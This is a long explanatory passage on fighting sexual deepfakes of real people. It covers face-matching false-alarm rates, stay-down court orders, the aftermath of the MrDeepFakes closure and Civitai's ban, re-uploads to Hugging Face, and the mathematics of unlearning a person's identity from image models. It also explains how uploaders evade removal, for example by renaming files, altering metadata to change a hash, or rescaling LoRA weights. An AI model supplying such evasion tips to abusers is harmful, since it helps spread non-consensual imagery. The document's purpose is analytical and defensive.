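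Face matching also reduces privacy. To find an enrolled creator, YouTube's software has to detect the faces of other people in a video, including children. YouTube says it immediately discards the data for faces that don't match. But a victim who wants protection from misuse of her face must still first give a company a template of her face and her identity document.

### False alarms at scale

Even an accurate matcher can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day and checks each one against one woman's face. On a given day, 50 of them are fakes of her. The software wrongly matches one unrelated upload in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but they show the scale of the problem:

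false alarms = 100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000

correct alarms = at most 50

So at least 20 of every 21 alarms are wrong, even though the software correctly ignores 99.999% of unrelated uploads. If the woman reviews the matches herself, as on YouTube, and spends 30 seconds on each, one day's matches take her almost nine hours. If 1,000 people enrol, with the same error rate for each, the software raises about a million false alarms a day.

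A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the fakes, particularly those that show the face at an angle or in poor light. For sexual images, a more promising option is to run a nudity classifier first and compare faces only in the uploads it flags. If 1% of uploads contain nudity, a million remain to be checked, and the same error rate gives 10 false alarms alongside up to 50 correct ones. The real figures would be less favourable, because the classifier would miss some fakes and some performers do look like the victim. But the base-rate problem still seems much more manageable for NCII than for impersonation in general, where a fake may look like any other video of someone talking.

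### Legal duties to keep content down

A stay-down duty requires a platform to stop removed content from being posted again. The narrowest such duties cover only known files. SWGfL's *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force* (2026) notes that the US Act does not prescribe a technology for finding identical copies, and suggests StopNCII as a suitable one. British rules rely more openly on automated matching. In November 2026, IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reported that Ofcom was extending hash matching for such imagery to more sites, including pornography services. A new picture would escape these duties unless its hash was close to one on the list.

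The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed removal orders to cover more than exact copies in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019). A Facebook user had shared an article with a photo of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, and added a comment that called her a "corrupt oaf", among other insults. Austrian courts found the comment defamatory. They then had to decide how far Facebook's duty extended when other people posted the same or similar insults.

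EU law forbids member states to impose a general duty on platforms to monitor everything their users post. The rule was in the E-Commerce Directive at the time and is now in the Digital Services Act. The Court held that it still allows a national court to order the removal of identical content, whoever posts it. A national court can also order the removal of "equivalent" content, but only if the message remains essentially unchanged and the order specifies what to look for, such as the person's name. Any differences from the original must not require the platform to judge for itself whether the new post is unlawful. Within those limits, the platform can leave the search to automated tools.

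The test suits text better than generated pictures. Software can search for a name next to a particular insult, but with a new fake nude, someone has to establish that it shows the same woman, that it is sexual and that she did not agree to it. One could argue that every such picture conveys the same message as the first. An order might also settle these questions in advance by recording that the woman has authorised no nude images of herself and requiring the platform to combine face matching with a nudity classifier. But the platform would then have to check the faces of many people who have nothing to do with the case, which looks much closer to general monitoring. The Court did not have to consider face matching in 2019.

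In March 2025, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt applied the idea of equivalence to deepfake videos in which a doctor known from television appeared to advertise weight-loss products. It held that Meta, once it knew about one unlawful video, had to block equivalent ones without waiting for another notice. The court's examples of equivalent content were posts with the same text and image but a different resolution, crop, colour filter or border. Perceptual hashing is designed to handle roughly these kinds of changes. The ruling would be much harder to apply to a video with a new script and setting.

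Indian courts have issued orders that protect a person's likeness generally, instead of only blocking copies of an earlier post. The Delhi High Court developed "dynamic" injunctions in a 2019 case about film piracy, *UTV Software v 1337x*, because blocked sites kept returning at new addresses. It allowed the copyright owners to add those addresses to the existing order through a court registrar, without suing again. Indian judges have since made similarly open-ended orders to protect personality rights, which give people control over the use of their name, face and voice. In 2023, the same court barred named and unknown defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's likeness, including with AI. In May 2025, it granted the spiritual teacher Sadhguru what it called a "dynamic+" injunction against sites that used AI to imitate him.

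An order of this kind covers a newly generated fake even if it looks nothing like the earlier ones, because the unlawful act is the unauthorised use of the person's likeness. The claimant doesn't have to show that two pictures are equivalent, but usually still has to find the new item and send the platform a link, so the injunction's main benefit is avoiding a new lawsuit. The Delhi court went further in October 2025 and told Google to use its own technology against recurring YouTube adverts that falsely showed Sadhguru under arrest.

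Such broad orders can also cover lawful uses. Judges often grant them before the people who posted the material have appeared in court, so there may be nobody to argue that a particular video is satire. Most of the known claimants are film stars and other public figures with lawyers. Someone in Nisha's position would have to bring a civil suit before she had any order to extend.

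## What happens when sites and model collections are taken offline

A removal request does little against a site whose operator wants the content there. But the authorities, or companies the site depends on, can take it offline, and a host can delete an entire collection of adapters. In May 2025, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites closed, and the adapter-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people. Researchers and journalists have tracked some of what followed.

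### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes shut down in early May 2025 and announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, on 28 April, but nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the shutdown. The site had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* treats the vote and the closure as one event and looks at three other sites where people share sexual deepfakes: 4chan and two it does not name. It counts new posts each week from November 2024 to September 2025. On the two unnamed sites, it also counts newly active contributors, meaning people who had posted nothing in the previous two months.

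The difficulty is to know how many posts these sites would have received anyway. The researchers estimated this with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other sections of the same site. Suppose that before the closure a site's deepfake section received about 1,400 posts a week, while one ordinary pornography section received 1,000 and another 2,000. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the deepfake section:

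0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 2,000 = 1,400

If the ordinary sections later grow to 1,100 and 2,200 posts a week, the same weights predict 1,540 deepfake posts. If the deepfake section actually receives 2,000, the estimated effect is 460 extra posts a week. These numbers are invented. The real calculation used up to 65 other sections and matched the deepfake section's posts week by week as well as on average.

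To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the event had affected it. They then ranked all the sections by how far each departed from its prediction after the event, relative to how far it had departed before.

| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra new contributors per week | Rank of the change in posts |
|---|---|---|---|
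| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | No usable estimate | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | No usable estimate | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Users are anonymous | 1st of 10 |

The increases were large on two of the sites. On Website A, the increase was about half of the deepfake section's average weekly posts over the whole study, and on 4chan it was about a third. The 4chan result is statistically weaker, because a section would rank first among ten by chance one time in ten. An outage had also taken 4chan offline for 11 days just before the vote.

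The researchers conclude that the activity moved to other sites instead of falling. Their evidence that it did not fall on these three sites is stronger than their evidence that it came from MrDeepFakes. On Website A, posts began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act, or reacted to Britain's 16 March deadline for sites to assess their risks under the Online Safety Act.

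The size of the increase is also hard to explain by migration alone. MrDeepFakes collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Website A alone gained more than five times as many a week. The comparison is rough, since MrDeepFakes was probably busier in its last years and a post can hold one picture or many. Better image and video generators spread during the same months and may have caused part of the growth. Ordinary pornography sections would not have grown for that reason, so the synthetic control estimate would have included this growth in the effect of the closure.

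The study also doesn't show whether total harm rose or fell, because it has no figures for what disappeared with MrDeepFakes, for private groups, or for how many people looked at the posts. MrDeepFakes had been the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, so its closure may have reduced the number of casual viewers even while committed users posted more elsewhere. However, Website A accepts only reasonably well-known adults as targets, while most requests on the 4chan board seemed to concern private individuals, whom users described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates. If people moved from a celebrity site to a board like 4chan's, the number of posts could stay the same while the harm shifted to people with fewer means of responding.

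### How forum users discuss the law

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines what such users wrote to each other. It draws on 282,154 comments from a different 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from June to November 2025. It reports that many participants knew about the new laws and were not worried by them. In October, one 4chan user asked whether the American law had led to any arrests. Another answered that it hadn't, and that people still posted celebrity deepfakes every day. In August, a user argued that British law still left AI pornography of celebrities legal.

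The researchers support this finding with a few such exchanges but did not count how many users dismissed the law. Forum posts also come only from people who stayed, and anyone the Act frightened into stopping would have posted nothing.

Other comments suggest that the law did change some people's behaviour. A few long-standing members wrote that they kept their more extreme material for encrypted private groups, which they believed the law did not cover. Another user said that a well-known maker of adapters restricted how he shared them because he was American. Fewer strangers will see pictures shared in a private group, but the woman in them is also less likely to learn that they exist.

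The risk of arrest has grown since then. In June 2026 US authorities made the first seizure of domain names under the Take It Down Act, taking two from a site that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2026, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). Seizing a domain name only disables an address, so an operator who still has the files can reopen at another one, though an arrest makes that less likely. Nobody seems to have measured yet whether posting rose on other sites afterwards.

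### How many models of real people there were

Closing a site removes finished pictures, whereas deleting a model collection removes the means of making them. Hawkins and colleagues made the most detailed count of what such collections held. At the end of 2024, they found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant a model of a real, identifiable person. Users had downloaded these files 14.9 million times, and four in five were LoRA adapters. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected their own data on 221,304 Civitai adapters and classed about 15%, or roughly 33,000, as deepfake adapters, which is close to the earlier count.

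Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 widely used variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a general-purpose platform for sharing AI models. Of the 2,083 variants they identified as targeting real people, 96% targeted women. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted a woman and one depicted a man.

Few uploaders openly advertised a sexual purpose. They tagged 4,998 of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 77 "nude". They had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual pictures of real people but not the adapters that could make them. An adapter could stay up as long as its sample pictures were decent. Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons, so their count cannot be used to tell how many downloads led to sexual images. A downloaded file may never have been used, or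 may have been used to make thousands of pictures.

Of the 2,804 accounts that had posted a celebrity model, half had posted just one, while a single user had posted 975. Banning the busiest accounts would therefore have stopped a large share of uploads. But training an adapter can take only about 15 minutes, so a maker who has kept the photographs can quickly replace a model that a host deletes.

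*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* examined 4,847 paid requests on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for a real person's likeness. Across all subjects, people requested adapters about twice as often as finished images.

### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to generate likenesses of real people. It cited pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The outlet expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

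Civitai's users began organising an archive when the company first indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its content rules. Later that month, Civitai announced the ban, giving uploaders a short period before their models disappeared, and the archiving sped up. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had traced more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Re-uploaders had given them generic names, so a visitor couldn't tell from a model's page whom it depicted.

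Hugging Face's rules did not clearly cover these files. Its content policy prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but an adapter is not itself a sexual picture, and 404 Media found no rule expressly banning models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier quoted a broader clause that prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Nearly all the adapters would have broken that clause.

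Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reported that the models were still up more than a week later. Transformer then sent the company the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of them, and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. Its spokesperson said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report such content.

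About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the company had taken down more of the reported material, including an adapter for making sexual images of a teenage-looking actress. But most of the uploaders still had their accounts, and many similar adapters remained. One user offered more than a dozen for making nudes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress.

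Hugging Face appears to act mainly on individual reports. In November 2026 it removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, while many others stayed up (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Some of its pages also let visitors run a model without downloading it. The watchdog group AI Forensics found that seven of the nine most popular image tools of this kind would undress a woman on a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

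### What people were making in early 2026

Eight months after Civitai's ban, sexual deepfakes were still easy to find on 4chan. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos of real people in posts collected from 4chan's adult requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. About a third were videos.

An estimated 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. Anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform counted as a celebrity. The software that classified the people shown was right on 88% of 100 test images. If all its mistakes had labeled celebrities as non-celebrities, the true share could be as low as 44%. But three-quarters of the 16,876 requests on the board also concerned non-celebrities, which would still be a majority after errors of that size.

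Cui and colleagues contrast the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift from celebrities to ordinary people. But the figures come from very different sites. MrDeepFakes, the subject of much of the earlier work, accepted only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board accepts anyone. Private people may have made up a large share of the victims on such boards for years without anyone counting them.

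Open-weight models made most of the material the researchers could trace. A commercial detector attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. It attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The image figures exclude real photos in which someone had altered only the clothing, because the detector often misclassified those as genuine.

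SDXL, the Stable Diffusion model with the most adapters in circulation, accounted for 36% of the celebrity images but only 18% of the others. People making celebrity images can use a ready-made adapter of a famous woman. Someone targeting a classmate will rarely find an adapter of her and doesn't need one, because current tools can work from a single photo. Civitai's ban on adapters therefore mainly protected famous people. The ban still allows a general-purpose video model that can animate any photo, because the model doesn't depict a particular person.

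The researchers also followed links to models that people had shared on the board or in guides linked from it. Of 4,216 working links, 1,451 led to models whose makers described them as sexual. More than half of those models were adapters made to depict a specific person, and together they depicted 492 people, nearly all women. One archive held 98.7% of the sexual models. Almost everything there had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face, and the original host had deleted 63% of it at least once.

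That last figure means that about 900 models were still available after a deletion. It doesn't mean that 63% of deletions fail, because the sample contains only links that still worked, which excludes any model that a host had deleted and nobody had saved.

The archive is an obvious target for enforcement because it holds nearly all the files. Closing it would break most of the links that circulated on the board. But the archive exists because users expected earlier collections to close and copied them in time, and they could do so again.

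### Why nobody can recall a released model

The developer of an open-weight model has no list of who holds a copy, and the people misusing the model want to keep it. This makes a recall harder than it is for a faulty car part, where the manufacturer knows which cars contain the part and the owners want it replaced.

Adapters are also small. One with 50 million numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, about as much as a short video. A home computer can store thousands of them, and anyone can send one to a friend in a few minutes.

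Even near-perfect cooperation would leave copies behind. The celebrity models on Civitai had about 433 downloads each on average. Suppose that 433 different people each have a copy of one adapter, that someone asks all of them to delete it, and that each has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that every copy disappears is

0.99⁴³³ ≈ 0.013

or 1.3%. On average about four copies would survive, and one is enough to put the file back online. The real number of holders will be lower for many adapters, since some people download a file twice or lose it. Their willingness to comply would be lower too.

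A host can still try to block re-uploads. Civitai identifies each model by a cryptographic hash, and Wagner and Cetinic compiled a list of the deleted models that included these hashes. Hugging Face could have checked uploads against such a list and blocked every exact copy. This would have taken little effort and might have caught many of the 5,000 re-uploads. But an uploader could evade the check by editing a line of descriptive text in the file, which would change the hash without affecting the pictures the model generates.

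Comparing the weights themselves would be more robust, but a host would have to compare the product of a LoRA adapter's two grids, B and A, because the adapter's effect depends only on that product. Someone could double every number in B and halve every number in A, changing both grids without changing the product or the pictures. Even comparing products would miss an adapter trained afresh on the same photographs, because a new training run ends with different numbers.

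A host could also test an adapter by generating a few sample pictures and checking whether they show a recognisable person. But the host would then be producing images of people without their consent, and it would need reference photos of everyone it wanted to protect. Hawkins and colleagues propose a simpler rule that uploaders must show evidence of consent before a platform publishes a model of a real person. This rule doesn't require comparing files, but the host must still notice that a model depicts someone, even when the file has a name like "test model".

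### Whether licence terms can be enforced

Many developers attach conditions to their weights. Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids using the model to harass or defame people or to break the law. Anyone who passes on a modified version must impose the same restrictions. Someone who uses the model to make NCII is therefore probably in breach. The conditions vary between models. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict how people use the model.

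A developer could try to enforce such terms by suing for breach of contract or copyright infringement, but both claims have weaknesses. A contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a stranger's re-upload may never have seen the terms. US copyright protects works of human authorship, and it is unsettled whether that includes millions of numbers that a training program calculated. It is also harder to argue that someone who shares an adapter is copying the base model, because an adapter contains none of the base model's numbers.

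The victim would usually have no claim under the licence, because she is not a party to it. She would have to rely on the developer, which gains little from suing an anonymous user who has no money. There seems to be no reported case of a developer enforcing a licence against someone for making NCII. Even a successful suit would bind only the defendant and would not affect other people's copies.

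Licences look more useful against businesses. A company that runs an open-weight model behind a paid "nudify" app has revenue to lose and may have an address where lawyers can write to it. If courts accept that copyright protects model weights, a developer could also send removal notices to hosts that distribute modified versions of its model. X's quick response to copyright notices in 2024 suggests that this could work on large American platforms.

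### The case for closing them anyway

Although copies survive, closures can make abuse harder for people with little skill or patience. In July 2025 a 4chan user complained that, since Civitai's ban, people had to make new adapters privately, and that none could be found for two of the women the user wanted. Medeiros and colleagues also recorded a brief rise in mentions of models and other resources in July and August. They suggest that sharing may have moved to 4chan after the ban, but their data begin on 9 June, when the ban was already in place, so they can't compare activity before and after it.

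Many people who want such pictures depend on others to make them. Cui and colleagues could match only 23% of requests on their board with a response. On the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 0.4% of requests for an image received a direct reply with one. The two figures are not comparable, because Cui's team matched faces anywhere in the same thread and Medeiros's team looked for direct replies. Both methods probably miss some responses, but the figures suggest that a great deal of demand goes unmet. More demand would go unmet if fewer people could find working tools.

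Supply was also concentrated. Cui and colleagues found that 61 named users together posted about a fifth of all the material, and 17 of them gave others technical advice. Medeiros and colleagues saw 71 users begin posting generated images, 40 of whom had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught or shared tools. The researchers had no comparison group, so the teaching may not have caused these users to start. But a platform that removed guides and their authors would remove help that newcomers evidently use.

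Consistent enforcement by a host appears to work better than occasional removals. Civitai banned photorealistic models of minors long before it banned models of real adults, and reported blocking about 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no photorealistic models of minors in their study. On Reddit, mentions of the most heavily promoted nudify app collapsed after its operator changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel credits users earned by recruiting others. Some of those users moved to competing apps.

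Payment companies got Civitai to ban these models after years of critical press coverage had not. But their influence has limits. When card processors withdrew, Civitai turned to cryptocurrency, as *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* notes. Money also matters less to the people who make the adapters than to the site that hosts them. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that tips for all the celebrity models on Civitai came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model, and much of the exchange on 4chan is free.

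How much lawful activity a ban disrupts depends on what the host removes. By Wagner and Cetinic's count, about 85% of Civitai's adapters were not made to copy a real person. Many reproduced fictional characters, and users also make adapters for art styles. A ban on real people's likenesses does not affect these. It does remove some legitimate work, such as an adapter of Vladimir Putin that someone might use for satire, or one that an actor commissioned of herself. An exception for documented consent would protect the actor's adapter but not the satirist's.

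Removing the base models would be far more disruptive. Hawkins and colleagues found that 93% of the Stable Diffusion variants they examined, and 71% of the Flux variants, were not built to depict real people. Taking down Stable Diffusion or Flux would inconvenience everyone who relies on those variants, while people who had already downloaded the weights could still use them to make NCII.

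## How a person is unlearned from a model

Even if every adapter that reproduces an actor's likeness disappeared from the internet, a base model that had learned her face in training could still generate it. Identity unlearning alters the model itself so that it no longer produces a particular person's face or voice. A developer might do this at her request or because a court ordered it. Afterward, the model should not produce her likeness when users ask for it, and other people should look and sound the same as before. The process should also cost far less than retraining the model.

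Researchers test a method by generating the same kinds of output before and after the change. For a celebrity, they can use software that recognises famous faces and count the pictures that show her. For anyone else, a face-recognition network converts each generated face into a template, as in YouTube's likeness detection, and software compares it with a template from her real photos. The usual score is cosine similarity. For templates p and q it is

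similarity = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

where p · q is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖p‖ is the length of p. Identical templates score 1, and those of unrelated people score close to 0.

A method that ruined every face would score perfectly on this test, so researchers repeat the test with people they did not mean to remove. Many also check general picture quality, often with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures and is better when lower.

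### Breaking the link between a name and a face

Most image generators take a written prompt, so the early methods changed how a model responds to a name. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues, 2023) introduced one now known as ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion). It requires no photographs, only the name of whatever the developer wants to erase.

ESD uses the original model to train a copy of itself. The program gives the original a noisy picture x′ twice, once with the name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two noise estimates is the effect of the name. The copy has to learn the estimate without the name, minus a multiple of that effect:

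target = ε₀(x′, ∅) − η [ε₀(x′, name) − ε₀(x′, ∅)]

Here ε₀ is the noise estimate of the frozen original model, ∅ is the empty prompt, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The program adjusts the weights of the copy until the copy's noise estimate for the name is close to the target.

Suppose the original model estimates noise of 0.5 at one point in the picture without the name and 0.8 with it. The name's effect is 0.3, so with η = 1 the target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A copy that only learned to ignore the name would estimate 0.5. Training it to estimate 0.2 instead steers the picture away from her face. But the formula has no term that preserves other people's faces, which depend on many of the same weights.

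*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that edits a model without any training. It changes the cross-attention layers, through which a prompt influences the picture. The model first converts a word or name into a list of numbers c, its embedding. Each cross-attention layer then multiplies c by two grids of weights. The output of one determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and the output of the other determines what the word contributes there.

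UCE replaces each old grid W₀ with a new grid W that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

The left-hand sum runs over the names to erase. Each has an embedding cᵢ and a neutral replacement with embedding cᵢ*, such as "a woman". The right-hand sum runs over a list of names to preserve, with embeddings cⱼ. So the erased name should produce what "a woman" used to produce, while every preserved name should produce what it did before. The best W has an exact formula, which is why researchers call this closed-form editing:

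W = (Σ W₀ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product c cᵀ is a grid. The superscript −1 denotes the inverse, which does not exist if the lists contain too few names. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a paper on a related method, includes a third term in the sum that guarantees that the inverse exists.

The edit can also change phrases that the developer did not mean to change. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and W₀ is the single row (2, 1). W₀ maps the target's name, (1, 0), to 2, the phrase "a woman", (0, 1), to 1, and the name of another actor whom the developer wants to preserve, (1, 1), to 3. The formula produces W = (1, 2), which maps the target's name to 1, the old value for "a woman", and keeps the other actor's name at 3. But "a woman" now maps to 2, because nobody put it on the preserved list.

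Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves much more room for edits that don't interfere with each other. UCE takes less than a minute once the developer has chosen the names. In a test with 1,000 artists' names, Gandikota and colleagues erased some and preserved the rest. The unedited model had an FID (lower is better) of 14.5. This rose to 15.1 with 100 artists erased and to 72.4 with 500, when the pictures had deteriorated badly.

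Other methods combine training with editing. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a way to train a model, in about five minutes, to replace a concept with a chosen "anchor" concept. MACE (2024) trains one LoRA adapter per concept and merges up to 100 of them into the model. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE doesn't work on generators that build a picture piece by piece, while UCE works on any model with the right kind of cross-attention layer.

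### Models that draw in a few steps

Many services now run "distilled" image models, which produce a picture in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that older unlearning methods work poorly on them. Those methods are designed for a long series of small corrections, but a distilled model determines the content of a picture almost immediately.

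The researchers' own method, CePU, trains on pairs of pictures. To remove Angelina Jolie, they had the model generate 64 pictures of her. They then added noise to each picture and had the model remove the noise, using the same prompt but with "a woman" in place of her name. This produced 64 pictures with similar poses and backgrounds but a different face. CePU trains the model to favor the anonymous version even when the prompt contains Jolie's name.

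The training uses a property of distilled models. Such a model should predict the same finished picture whether its input contains slightly more or slightly less noise. Let f(x, name) be the finished picture that the model predicts from the noisy picture x. For each training picture the program makes two noisy versions, x₁ and x₂, with slightly different amounts of the same noise, and computes

D = ‖f(x₁, name) − f(x₂, name)‖² − ‖f₀(x₁, name) − f₀(x₂, name)‖²

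where f₀ is the frozen original model. D is positive if the new model's predictions have become less consistent than the original's. With D⁺ for the anonymous picture and D⁻ for the picture of Jolie, the program minimises

loss = −log σ(−β [D⁺ − D⁻]) + λR

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both values of D are zero, so the first term is −log ½, or about 0.69. This term shrinks as the model becomes more consistent on the anonymous picture than on Jolie's. R measures how much the model's predictions for "a woman" prompts have changed, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A higher β keeps the model closer to the original.

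The researchers removed Jolie and Brad Pitt in separate experiments. Afterwards they generated 64 pictures of the target from new prompts, plus 64 of each of four other actors, and ran a celebrity detector on all of them. For Jolie, on a model called DreamShaper V8, they found:

| | Jolie recognised | Four other actors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61% | 68% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers only | 0% | 20% |
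| UCE | 0% | 26% |
| CePU | 0% | 55% |

All three methods removed Jolie, but ESD and UCE also made most pictures of the other actors unrecognisable. CePU did much less damage, although about one in five of the pictures that had shown the right person no longer did. When CePU removed Pitt, recognition of him fell from 58% to 0%, and recognition of the other actors fell from 68% to 59%.

The method worked less well on the closely related DreamShaper V7, where the detector still recognised Jolie in 19% of pictures, down from 80%, and Pitt in 8%, down from 62%. Success on one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another. The training takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, whereas unlearning a slower base model and distilling it again took the researchers about a day on four.

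### Unlearning a face that the user supplies

Removing a name from a model doesn't stop a harasser who uploads a photo, but unlearning can still work in some portrait tools. These tools convert the photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and draw a new picture from it. A developer can change how such a tool responds to one person's face. This wouldn't stop an editor that keeps the photo's own pixels, such as one that changes the clothes but not the face.

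Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, worked with Arc2Face, a model that generates portraits from a face template. They adapted ESD's formula by replacing the empty prompt with the face of another person, the anchor:

target = ε₀(x′, a) − η [ε₀(x′, f) − ε₀(x′, a)]

Here f is the face to forget and a is the anchor. Arc2Face draws a generic face when it gets no template, but the researchers expected that steering towards that face would disturb other features and damage quality. If the anchor looks too much like the target, the model barely has to change, and if it looks too different, the pictures get worse. The researchers therefore chose anchors whose templates had a similarity of about 0.2 to the target's. A separate penalty, with a weight of 10, keeps the model's predictions for everyone else close to the old ones.

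Researchers tested PIU on CelebA-HQ, a collection of about 30,000 celebrity photos, by removing 50 people, each from a fresh copy of the original model. They had an average of 15 photos per person and used about two-thirds for training. The average similarity between generated faces and the target fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while for other people it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. With UCE, which they adapted to the same model, the target's similarity was 0.59.

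A smaller test with ten people shows what each part of PIU contributes:

| | Similarity to the target | Similarity for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Copying the anchor only (η = 0) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Adding the penalty that protects others | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Also subtracting the target's effect (η above 0) | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, the model no longer reproduces the target but badly distorts everyone else. Adding only the penalty preserves the others but brings back much of the target. Also subtracting the effect of her face removes her again, with little distortion of the others.

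The final average of 0.31 is still above the 0.2 that the researchers used to pick someone clearly different, so some of the pictures may well resemble her. PIU also creates a problem for the anchor, who in these experiments was another person in the dataset. Someone who asks for sexual pictures of the unlearned woman could get pictures that look like the anchor instead. A developer who used PIU against NCII would need an invented face as the anchor.

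Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, avoid choosing a replacement person. They leave the image generator alone and retrain only the encoder, the part that converts an uploaded photo into an embedding. The embedding also records things like pose and lighting, so they first have to work out which numbers depend on identity. They use face-swapping software to put someone else's face into the target's photo and compare the embeddings of the two pictures:

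Δz = z − z_swap

The 40% of entries with the largest differences, positive or negative, count as identity-related. A mask M contains a 1 for each of these and a 0 for the rest. The "virtual identity" that replaces the target is

z̃ = z + α (M ⊙ Δz)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and α sets the size of the shift. Suppose an embedding has five numbers, with z = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7) and z_swap = (0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7). Then Δz = (0.5, 0, −0.1, −0.6, 0). The first and fourth entries differ most, so the mask selects those two. With α = 2, the virtual identity is (1.9, 0.2, 0.5, −1.1, 0.7). The identity-related entries have moved far from their old values, in the opposite direction from the swapped face, and the other three are unchanged. Shi and colleagues use a much larger α of 100.

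They then train the encoder to output z̃ whenever it receives the target's photo, and to keep its old output for anyone else's. This requires only one photo of the target. After they removed one person from a portrait generator called FastComposer, the similarity between the generated face and the photo used in training was 0.01. With other photos of the same person, which the encoder had not seen in training, it was 0.15. The second figure matters more in practice because a harasser can choose any photo. For people the researchers meant to keep, the similarity was 0.55. They give no figure for the target before unlearning, but 0.55 is a rough guide to what the tool normally achieves.

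Removing five people together gave similar results, with scores of 0.15 on unseen photos and 0.53 for everyone else. The researchers asked 54 volunteers to judge pairs of pictures generated before and after unlearning. The volunteers thought both pictures showed the same person in 7% of cases after one person was removed, and in 12.5% after five were. The retrained encoder also worked in PhotoMaker, another portrait generator, without further training. A company that uses the same encoder in several tools could therefore handle a removal request once for all of them.

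### Sparing people who resemble the target

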